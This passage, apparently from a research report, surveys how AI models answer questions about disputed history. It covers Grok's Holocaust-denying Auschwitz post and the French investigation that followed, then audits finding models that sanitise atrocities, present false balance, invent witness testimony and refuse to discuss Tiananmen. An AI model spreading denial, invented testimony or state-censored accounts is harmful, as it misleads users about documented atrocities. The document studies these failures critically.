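Grok later described the post as wrong. When Associated Press reporters tested it that Friday, it gave accurate answers about Auschwitz, according to the agency's report in Newsday, but X had offered no explanation. In May 2025, Grok's output had also cast doubt on whether the Nazis murdered six million Jews, which it later attributed to a programming error.

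The Paris prosecutor's office added Grok's Auschwitz post to an existing investigation of X and said it would analyse how the AI worked, according to the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*. The French human rights group LDH had also filed a complaint, according to its *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026), published when police searched X's Paris offices that February. Musk did not attend an interview in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). He had dismissed the wider investigation as politically motivated in July 2025, before the Auschwitz post.

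In May 2026 the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed several suspected offences, most unrelated to history. One was disputing a crime against humanity, which it described as "facilitated" by Grok. It asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the head of the office's cybercrime section was still calling for this in Musk's case in late August. The description treats Grok as the means of the offence, so the judges will have to consider which people or companies, if any, are responsible for it.

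Anthropic published its test results four days before the Auschwitz post, and Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness. The version of Grok that runs on X has its own instructions and may behave differently from the one Anthropic tested. Even so, a company could truthfully advertise a high score while its chatbot was denying the Holocaust in public.

### One question under five sets of rules

A user might ask, "Did the Chinese army massacre civilians in Beijing in June 1989?" Historians agree that soldiers fired on unarmed crowds and killed at least several hundred people, mostly in the streets leading to Tiananmen Square, but they don't know the exact number. The Chinese government maintains that the army put down a riot, and it defends the decision to use force.

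| Rules | What they imply for the answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with the evidence, and a mention of Chinese censorship |
| Anthropic | Yes. If the user requests the government's case, Claude should write it and add the evidence against it |
| White House | Yes, acknowledging that the death toll is uncertain |
| China | A refusal or the official account |
| France | No requirement, since the denial law doesn't cover these killings |

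No answer satisfies both the first and fourth rows. OpenAI avoids the conflict because it doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but a company that wants to sell one model everywhere has to choose which row to satisfy or give different answers in different countries.

Following local law is not a good general solution. It would stop a model from denying the Holocaust to users in France, but it would also make the model hide the killings of 1989 from users in China. The French law protects a finding that historians anywhere are free to test, while Chinese historians can't openly test their government's account of 1989.

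The conflict can also arise within one country. If a user in France asked for the best case that the gas chambers were only for disinfection, Anthropic's instructions for Opus 4.7, read literally, would favour writing it and adding a rebuttal, but publishing the result there could be a crime. An explanation of how deniers' arguments work, with each false claim corrected where it appears, would be more useful to a student who needs to recognise them, because someone can easily copy a persuasive essay without the rebuttal.

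### "Neutral", "accurate" and "even-handed"

The White House asks for both accuracy and neutrality, as if a model that achieved one would achieve the other. Whether it would depends on what "neutral" means. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their levels of approval balanced. Stray tested this on 20 issues with 7,434 participants and found that answers could win high approval from both sides, even when the sides strongly disagreed with each other.

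That is encouraging for disputes about policy or values, but judging neutrality by approval can go wrong when one side rejects a fact. Suppose that 95% of people in one country approve of an accurate account of a massacre, but only 20% do in the country whose army carried it out. A vague account that mentions "a tragic incident" gets 60% in both. On these invented figures, the sanitised account counts as more neutral because its approval is equal in both countries and higher on average, at 60% against 57.5%. Stray's results suggest that good writing, such as a fair statement of the other side's position, can narrow the gap, but a government can also widen it by teaching people to reject the facts.

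"Even-handed" has two meanings that lead to different answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. If it means treating each side equally well, a model should present the Chinese government's account as strongly as the historians'. Under the other meaning, holding each side to the same standard of evidence, the government's account does much worse because the government has suppressed the records and testimony needed to check it. This second meaning is close to Justice Gray's requirement that a historian apply the same scrutiny to every account. It also guards against exaggeration by the government's critics. A secret British cable from 1989 put the dead at 10,000, and a model should examine the basis for that figure just as it should for an official Chinese one.

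With that second meaning, the three words are compatible as long as the model applies them to different parts of the answer. The model should be accurate about the shootings, even-handed in judging estimates of the death toll, and neutral only about questions the evidence can't settle, such as whether the protesters could have won reforms by leaving the square earlier.

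## What do models do when asked about disputed events?

Researchers audit models by putting the same questions to several of them and scoring the answers. The audits of disputed history seem to contradict each other. In one from June 2026, models acknowledged a dispute in 95% of their answers, while in another no model did so reliably. But the researchers asked different kinds of questions and used different scoring rules, and some of the models they tested are now old.

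### Five hundred events in eleven formats

Ortu and colleagues covered the most events, with 500 from 45 countries and regions in their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo. Nearly all are from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they prepared neutral requests in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check, for a total of 5,500. In a second set, they used the same formats but pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations". Three LLM judges then decided by majority whether each answer was closer to the factual narrative. The table shows how often answers failed.

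| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini (xAI) | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (Mistral) | 31.6% | 96.9% |

All five are small or mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, and none was its developer's strongest even then. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

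When asked neutrally, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist narrative outright. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 0.8% of its failures, or about one answer in a thousand, and Mistral-7B in 4.2%, or about one in 75. Sanitisation and false balance together made up between 72% and 86% of each model's failures. Ortu and colleagues' examples of sanitisation include describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine as "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini's failures were more often false balance (44.7%) than sanitisation (at most 42%), although Ortu and colleagues call sanitisation the main failure in every model.

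Some failures fit neither description. One request, for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, was unusually vague and did not name Kyshtym. The model made up a dam failure that killed hundreds of people. The four-point scale has no grade for invented events.

Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters failed least often. Lack of space explains only part of this. The posts were limited to 280 characters, which is enough to name Soviet policy as a major cause of the famine in Ukraine, give the death toll and state what historians dispute. The speeches were about as long as the policy briefs, so their ceremonial purpose probably mattered more than their length.

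The scoring may partly explain the debate format's poor result. The requests were for one paragraph on each side of a disputed claim, but the judges had to fail any answer that didn't leave the reader believing the factual narrative.

Results also varied by country. Answers about Guinea failed 38% of the time across 50 events, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Iran had the highest rate, 53%, but this was based on a single event. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from fewer good English-language sources about countries such as Guinea. Errors in the dataset could also contribute. For example, the entry on Guinea's Cultural Revolution has 1960 in its title but 1968 as the start date in its factual narrative. A specialist would probably have noticed this discrepancy, but no professional historian helped build the dataset or evaluate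 the answers.

### How far can we trust the judges?

The three judges agreed on 78% of the pass-or-fail decisions but on only 59% of the four-point grades, so the overall failure rates are more reliable than the division between sanitisation and false balance.

Ortu and colleagues also asked five volunteers, all graduate students in natural language processing, to grade 30 answers, and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the volunteers was 0.56. Agreement between the judges' majority verdict and the volunteers' was 0.72, and the two verdicts matched on 86% of answers. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as people.

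That conclusion is too strong. A majority vote evens out individual mistakes, so two majorities will usually agree more than two individuals do. With only 30 answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The volunteers were also not historians, and may have missed the same errors about Guinea or North Korea that the judges missed.

### When the user asks for a distorted account

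The failure rates above 80% come from requests that asked models to distort history, so they largely measure whether models follow instructions. Ortu and colleagues treat them as evidence that models can't resist distortion. Writing a one-sided text on request is not always an error, since a novelist may need a speech for a propagandist, and a teacher may want an example of denial for students to critique. The four-point scale gives a requested argument the lowest grade if it states the claim as fact instead of attributing it to someone, although people normally write persuasive speeches that way.

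The objection works better for some formats than for others. Museum visitors don't see the request behind a label, so a label denying a massacre misleads them no matter who requested it. A fact check that reaches a false verdict on request is worse, because its purpose is to be accurate. A debate paragraph does little harm, because its audience expects an opposing one. Failure rates for each format would therefore be more useful than a single rate for each model.

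The ranking of the models also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-nano judged the answers, GPT-4.1-mini failed least often, at 72%, and Mistral-7B most often, at 97%. When Gemma-3 judged them, Qwen3-32B failed least often, at 80%, and Grok-3-mini most often, at 92%. All the judges rated most answers as compliant.

### Who invented the radio?

Disputes about inventions are less painful than disputes about massacres, and each claimant has an obvious home country, which makes it easier to compare answers across languages. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 21 invention disputes in June 2026. Five models were American (GPT-5.3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3), five were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Seed-2.0-Lite, Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1), and one was French (Mistral Small). Most were recent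 at the time, though developers have since released stronger ones.

Guey and colleagues asked their questions in twelve languages and two forms. One form was an open question about who invented something, and the other was a choice between two named candidates. They put every question to every model five times and collected about 75,900 answers.

Only 4.6% of the answers flattened the dispute by naming one inventor as settled fact and leaving out every rival. Another 34.9% gave a main inventor but also named a rival or mentioned a dispute, and 60.5% presented the credit as open. The rate of flattening was low partly because about four-fifths of the answers were to questions that already named two candidates. The models left out every rival in 3.1% of those answers, compared with 11.2% when the question was open-ended, which is how most people would ask it.

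The rate also depended on the invention. It was zero for calculus, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket, and 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much more famous than his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu.

Language affected which claimants the models mentioned:

| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
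| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| The Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

Guey and colleagues estimate that the odds of a model mentioning a claimant were about 80% higher when the question was in that claimant's language, after adjusting for answer length, question form and each claimant's prominence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 143%, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. They suspect that the text available in each language is responsible, though they could not examine the training data.

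An answer can acknowledge a dispute without naming everyone involved. Fewer than 1% of the answers about radio gave a single inventor, but about half of those in languages other than Russian left out Popov. An answer that named Nikola Tesla as Guglielmo Marconi's rival would count as acknowledging the dispute, but it could leave an English-speaking reader unaware that Russia honours Popov every year on Radio Day. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about him, but they are concerned that users get no warning that the answer depends on the language they asked in.

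The audit can't detect false balance, because it records which names appear and not how good their claims are. Historians have long agreed that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so shared credit is the settled answer, but the coding shows the credit as open in 99% of the answers about calculus. Either the models exaggerated the dispute or the coding failed to distinguish shared credit from an open question. Two language models did the coding, and no person checked it. The two agreed on 98.4% of decisions about which names an answer contained but only 79.1% of decisions about how open it left the credit.

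### Romania's past in four languages

Language could matter more where neighbouring countries teach rival histories. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Two of the statements were that Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918 and that Ion Antonescu's regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. The models included Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-20b and several from DeepSeek, so the results describe models available in 2025.

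Cocu and colleagues asked each model to answer yes or no, then rate its agreement with the statement from 1 to 10, then write an essay of up to 500 words. They ran the yes-or-no questions four times under identical conditions. A model gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. In the other cases, its answer changed by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. Models also often contradicted themselves between formats, for instance by answering yes and then giving the statement a low rating.

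Answers in different languages agreed almost completely about Antonescu's responsibility for the Holocaust. They differed most on subjects tied to national stories. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the most common answer across models and languages, the Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on the population of Transylvania. The Russian answers scored 0.15 on whether Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist leader, made "irrefutable" early contributions to people's welfare. Some smaller differences between languages may be noise, given how often a model changed its answer within one language.

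A professional medievalist helped to phrase the statements, which Cocu and colleagues describe as debated points that can ultimately be answered, but not all of them can be. One is the moral judgement that the Treaty of Trianon, which in 1920 confirmed Hungary's loss of most of its territory, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. The instructions ruled out "It depends", and either yes or no would flatten the question. If a model changes its answer between runs, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the history.

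### Other tests across languages

*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) audits chatbot answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In September 2023, the team asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and collected 666 answers. People, not language models, scored the answers against accounts based on the work of Western and Ukrainian experts. The products tested are long out of date.

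At best, about half of an application's answers in a given language fully matched the experts'. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, the share was about 30% or less. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, sometimes including quotations from nonexistent witnesses. When asked how many Jews the Germans killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The established figure is about 33,000, so the range made a well-documented number look doubtful.

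When asked about atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat also added words of condemnation to more than 60% of its answers in Ukrainian and to none in English. Makhortykh and colleagues worry that such differences create a false ranking of atrocities. But they asked each question only once in each language, so some of the variation could be chance fluctuation like that found by Cocu and colleagues.

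More recent tests, though about present-day politics, show that some models are far more consistent across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, but Mistral's model did so on only 50.0%.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty between Chinese and English. That count seems to include Qwen3 Max, even though it was consistent, scoring zero out of ten in both languages. Only GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o Mini had perfect scores, which suggests that newer models aren't automatically better at this.

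### Choosing between two national accounts

A model's country of origin might also affect its answers. To test this, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from conflicts between pairs of countries among Britain, China, the United States and the Soviet Union. They gave each model a neutral description of the event and a statement of each country's viewpoint. The model had to choose one viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading. They tested two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the Chinese Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian GigaChat-Max. The results for events involving the United States and China were:

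| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 4.8% |

The models didn't simply side with their makers' countries. The Russian model chose the American view almost as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and the Chinese model chose it more often than the Chinese view. The numbers are small, since the dataset has only 14 events for this pair of countries and each model answered three times.

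Salnikov and colleagues interpret a preference for one country's viewpoint as bias, but we can't tell bias from good judgement because they didn't establish which viewpoint the evidence supported for each event. If the American viewpoint on an event is better documented, choosing it is correct, and calling both viewpoints equally correct is false balance. A model that chose each country's viewpoint half the time could be wrong about every event. The wording of the viewpoints may also have affected the models' choices, because language models drafted some of them before the researchers revised them.

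In experiments with altered instructions, asking GPT-4o-mini for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes barely changed how often it chose the American view, from 81.0% to 83.3%. Labelling each viewpoint with its country reduced GigaChat-Max's choice of the American view from 71.4% to 14.3%, and the model called both views equally correct 61.9% of the time. The arguments hadn't changed, so the model must have been responding to the countries' names.

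Salnikov and colleagues then swapped the labels on the Chinese and American views, so that each was attributed to the other country. Llama 4 Maverick now called both views incorrect or misleading 76.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the swap may have confused the models, but this answer could also be correct, because a statement that attributes one government's position to another is misleading.

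When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese view at least 92% of the time. This resembles what Ortu and colleagues found when they asked for revisionism, and it has the same weakness as evidence of bias, because the models were following instructions.

A model's country of origin can matter a great deal when the government there controls what developers may publish. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, the model replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. The Taiwan answer is an example of flattening. The Tiananmen refusal is a separate failure that leaves the user with no account at all, and most audits of how models handle history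 don't measure it.

A Chinese model may answer much as an American one does on subjects the Chinese government has less reason to control. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek who caused the Armenian genocide, and both named the Ottoman government under the Committee of Union and Progress, in nearly the same words. But the question contained the word "genocide", so it didn't test whether either model would use the word unprompted.

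### Speaking as a survivor or an official

Some users ask a model to speak as someone from the past, a use that may appeal to schools and museums. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) studied this in *Who Holds the Pen?*, using 197 events between 2000 and early 2025. They had GPT-4o speak about each event twice, once as a person directly affected and once as someone less directly involved, such as an advocate or a diplomat. They also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers have since replaced all three models.

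To measure exaggeration, Lamia and colleagues had the model describe the event without a character and speak as the character without mentioning the event. They scored each answer by how far its language leaned towards the character and away from the event. Answers averaged 0.458 for characters directly affected by the event and 0.384 for more distant ones, a moderate but statistically significant difference.

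This may not be exaggeration in the ordinary sense. People who live through a disaster talk about themselves more than diplomats do, and Lamia and colleagues admit that their method may count expressive language as exaggeration. A comparison with the words of real survivors would help settle this, but they didn't make one.

Lamia and colleagues also used another language model to estimate how likely the two accounts in each pair were to contradict each other. The average was 7%, but it exceeded 80% for some events. They found that the average differed from zero in a statistical test, but this means little because probabilities nearly always average more than zero.

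One high-scoring pair is about George Ryan, the Illinois governor who commuted the death sentences of 167 prisoners in 2003. The simulated relative of a murder victim said that justice had been "erased", while the simulated reformer praised Ryan's moral courage. Both accept that Ryan commuted the sentences and disagree only about whether he was right. A reader who saw only the high score might conclude that the facts were in dispute.

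Grammar can affect who seems responsible. On average, GPT-4o used slightly more passive constructions when it spoke as the people directly affected, but the effect was small and went the other way for many events. In one case, a simulated North Korean officer said that a missile test "was carried out with precision", without saying by whom. Lamia and colleagues also count the officer's phrase "was a clear demonstration" as passive, but it is not passive, so their reading of individual examples calls for some caution. They found no significant difference in abusive language between the two kinds of speaker.

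For someone learning history, the greater danger is that an invented speaker sounds like a witness. GPT-4o's response in the role of a survivor of a 2019 mine collapse in Afghanistan included the words "I lost friends" and a description of escaping through a tunnel. The collapse killed forty people, but no survivor gave this testimony.

### Why the audits disagree

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a free database connected to Wikipedia. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason before answering made them worse at this overall. In the invention audit, by contrast, models acknowledged a rival or a dispute in more than 95% of answers.

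The subjects probably explain much of this difference. People who write about the invention of the radio are likely to mention the dispute over it, so a model will often have seen the dispute and the answer together. A Wikidata claim usually links a person, place or event to one value, such as a date of birth, and a question about it invites a single value. Less famous disputes generally seem harder. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that when sources directly contradicted each other, 32 models recalled both accounts only 18% of the time on average.

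A model's answer also depends on the task. According to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models tend to give balanced answers when users ask about a controversial question, but take sides when they have to act as judges. GPT-4o-mini, which appears in two of the history audits, illustrates this. When Salnikov and colleagues asked it to judge between American and Chinese viewpoints, it chose one of them every time. When Guey and colleagues asked models about inventions, every model, including GPT-4o-mini, acknowledged a rival or a dispute in at least roughly 88% of answers. Since this is the same model in both audits, its age can't explain the difference.

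The audits also gave models different opportunities to admit a dispute and credited different things:

| Audit | How a model could admit a dispute | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | In its own words | Mentioning a rival or a dispute |
| Ortu and colleagues | In its own words | Being closer to the factual narrative |
| Cocu and colleagues | In the essay, or with a middling rating | Giving the same answer across runs, languages and formats |
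| Salnikov and colleagues | By calling both views equally correct or both incorrect | Not favouring one country |

The scoring rule in *DELPHI*, a 2023 benchmark, treated the phrase "As an AI language model" as a sign that an answer acknowledged controversy. Models of that time often began answers with those words, so training a model to drop the phrase would have lowered its score even if the rest of every answer had stayed the same.

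Two audits can even reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a model answers the question about the Soviet famine by stating as fact that Stalin starved Ukrainians to destroy them as a nation. Ortu and colleagues' judges would probably pass this answer, because it is far closer to the truth than a denial, but under Guey and colleagues' rule it would count as hiding a dispute. If the model said that opinions differ and that drought and Soviet policy are equally good explanations, Ortu and colleagues' judges would fail it for false balance, but under Guey and colleagues' rule it would count as acknowledging disagreement. Training a model to do well on only one of these tests could make it do worse on the other.

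## How well do models weigh conflicting sources given to them?

When a model answers from memory, nobody can see which sources its answer depends on. Retrieval gives the model documents to work from, much as Wineburg's readers had eight texts about Lexington, and it could practise sourcing, contextualisation and corroboration on them. Researchers have tested corroboration most, sourcing less, and contextualisation hardly at all. Most of their tests use passages about health or climate, or facts about invented people, and few use historical documents.

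### Early tests without authors

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked five models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave them two passages from real web pages, one supporting each answer. The researchers recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with, then altered the passages to see what changed the result. Models agreed with a passage much more often if it began with a line saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references didn't help, and a neutral tone made little difference.

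Wan and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements don't match people's. But a neutral tone is poor evidence of reliability. One of Wineburg's students ranked the textbook first because it seemed to just report facts. Unchecked references are weak evidence too. A bigger limitation is that Wan and colleagues didn't show the models the pages' web addresses or dates, so the models had little chance to practise sourcing. All five models are also long out of date.

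The same year, *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collected 253 questions on which Wikipedia contradicts itself. One passage says that 761 people survived the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. Another says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which leaves 764 survivors. About a third of the conflicts, like this one, take some reasoning to find.

People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. When given both passages, the models answered fully correctly between 2% and 10% of the time. Telling the models to reflect any contradictions raised the score of the best one, Llama 3 70B, from 10.4% to 43.8%, but raised GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Llama improved mainly on the open conflicts and reached only 17.6% on the hidden ones.

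These scores make the models look worse than they were. The original instructions asked for "a short answer", which encourages a model to give one number. Answers that reported both numbers but preferred one also counted as only partially correct. That is reasonable for two anonymous passages from the same encyclopaedia, but a historian would try to resolve the conflict, not just report it. The first *Lusitania* passage lists 1,266 passengers and 696 crew, a total of 1,962 people, which is three more than the second passage gives, and a historian would want to know where each count came from.

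### Do newer models notice conflicts?

In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a harder task, with questions about climate and health and an average of five or six longer passages per question. Some of the answers in the passages conflicted and others were compatible. The researchers measured what share of the pairs of conflicting answers each model pointed out. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced.

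Without special instructions, the models reported between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (o3) of the conflicts. When instructed to look for conflicts, every model reported more, with GPT-4o rising to 65.4% and o3 to 84.4%. Much of the failure therefore came from how the models interpreted the request, not from an inability to find conflicts.

A person also examined 160 answers that four of the models gave without those instructions, and found errors in half of them. The most common error, at 42%, was choosing one answer and ignoring the rest, which is flattening. In 17% of cases, the model merged the answers into something vaguer, for instance by averaging the numbers. Averaging the Nanjing death toll estimates of 40,000 and 300,000 would give 170,000, a figure for which neither side has offered evidence. In 13%, the model made up information to explain the conflict away. This may be the worst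 of these errors, because it gives the reader a false reason to stop worrying about the disagreement.

On average, about one in six of the conflicts that models reported did not exist in the passages, which is a step towards false balance. Models did worst on questions where some answers conflicted and others didn't, finding 46.0% of the conflicts, and only 53.3% when asked to look for them. Most historical disputes, including the one over Lexington, are of this mixed kind.

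Corroboration involves pointing out where sources disagree and deciding what the disagreement means. The first part is easier, and the high school students in Cowgill and Waring's study managed it. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Nachshoni and colleagues scored models on the second.

### Repetition mistaken for corroboration

Historians don't count a document as independent evidence if it only repeats someone else's testimony, as Warren's letter about Lexington does. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether 13 open models make the same distinction, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations so that the models couldn't fall back on what they had learned in training.

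Schuster and colleagues gave each model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had it choose between them. They measured the probability the model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with them. If a model gave a date a probability of 0.5 when no source appeared and 0.7 when the table came from a government registry, its preference for the registry was 0.2.

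Most of the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
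| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models stayed with the government's. Showing one person's claim twice had nearly as much effect as adding a second person, while adding a second person without a second table had very little. The models responded to repeated text rather than the number of witnesses. Telling them that repetition shouldn't influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

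This is a serious weakness for history on the web, where one account can appear on hundreds of pages. However, the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and all the models had to answer without reasoning first. A stronger model that can write out its reasoning might notice that two tables have the same author, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test that.

### Do models use a source well?

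The ranking of governments above newspapers and individuals is a poor rule for disputed history, where the government may be the accused, though it is sensible for a date of birth. The Soviet commission's official death toll for Auschwitz, for example, was badly wrong. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking suits every context, and that people on the margins can be more credible than an institution. All of their models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A historian would instead ask whether the source was in a position to know and what it stood to gain.

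Models could also choose "Can't be answered," which is the right choice when two tables conflict and no sources are given. In that case, only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above one half, and eight gave it less than 10%.

A model may not rely on the source it rates as more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with how the models had resolved the conflicts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the preference the models stated was the opposite of the one they had shown. Wan and colleagues had found little connection between the passages models rated as convincing and the ones they followed. Like Nokes's eighth graders, a model can comment sensibly on a document's author without using that assessment in its answer.

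The opposite problem is that the stated author of a text can affect a model's judgement when it shouldn't. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on contentious topics, changing only the supposed author. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the stated author was "a person from China". On politics and international relations, it fell by about 24 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, and less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

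DeepSeek's agreement with a statement arguing that Taiwan is a sovereign state was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Historians do the reverse, giving extra weight to a witness who goes against his own side, as Pitcairn did at Lexington. But the statement about Taiwan is an argument rather than testimony, so its author's nationality shouldn't have changed the score in either direction.

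Those models are old, and more recent ones seem less easily swayed, at least on a less political task. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four of his own texts out of ten. He changed only the file name, using names such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen", and collected 10,944 marks. With Claude and Gemini, texts labelled "Chen" scored about 0.05 points lower on average than those labelled "Sergey". The difference with GPT was not significant.

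The averages hide larger effects on individual texts. Gemini marked an exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but marked a book extract 0.35 points lower. Changing the name on the book extract moved Claude's mark by up to 0.85 points, almost half the gap between its average marks for the best and worst texts.

In literary criticism, a model's reasons can change along with its verdict. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared the same passages, first with correct authorship labels and then with the labels swapped. The models praised or faulted the same features of a text depending on whether they thought a person had written it. A reader who saw only one of these explanations couldn't tell that the label had produced it.

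A perfect judge in these labelling experiments would ignore the label, because a text is equally well written whoever wrote it. With historical evidence, though, learning who wrote a source should often change how much a judge trusts it. Anyone who learns that Barker was on the green at Lexington and that Howard Fast was a novelist should trust Barker more. The experiments show that the stated author affects models' judgments, but not whether models can tell when it should. Testing that would require real documents whose authors had different opportunities to know the facts.

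### Reading a document in its time

The nearest thing to a test of contextualisation is ProHist-Bench, a benchmark about the examination system that selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write its 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria. Models must explain terms, set out facts, reason about institutions, and write an essay as a candidate of the time would have.

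Of the 18 models, the best scored 28 out of 100 on the first three kinds of task. GPT-5.2 scored 14 with its reasoning mode on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13. Several models did better when instructed to work as a professional historian, and Kimi K2 reached 36. Models scored much higher on essays, with Qwen3-Max at 87. Writing within the rules of a period is evidently easier for models than explaining how the period worked.

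Gao and colleagues found that most models couldn't tell how the meaning of a term had changed from one period to another. This is a failure of contextualisation, and historians are prone to it too, as with the word "peasants" in Stiles's diary. Dates are another basic part of context, and the benchmark itself gets one wrong. A sample task gives the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign as 1749, but it was 1781.

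Models scored lowest on integrating different viewpoints, meeting between 1% and 23% of these criteria. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are bad at resolving conflicting records. The evidence for this is thin, because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria concern viewpoints. Models also mostly answered from memory, so a low mark may mean that a model had never come across the rival view. The historians discarded questions that were too contested for stable marking criteria, which made the marking more reliable but removed the questions on which weighing viewpoints matters most.

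Gao and colleagues gave models retrieved passages, which might have shown whether their errors came from ignorance or poor judgement, but retrieval gave no consistent benefit. OpenAI's o3 scored 18 with only the professional instructions and 20 with retrieved passages, while Claude fell from 26 to 16. They attribute this to the search collections, which contain little good material on the subject. Historians who could consult references did far better than the models on terms and facts, though the models were competitive on reasoning and essays.

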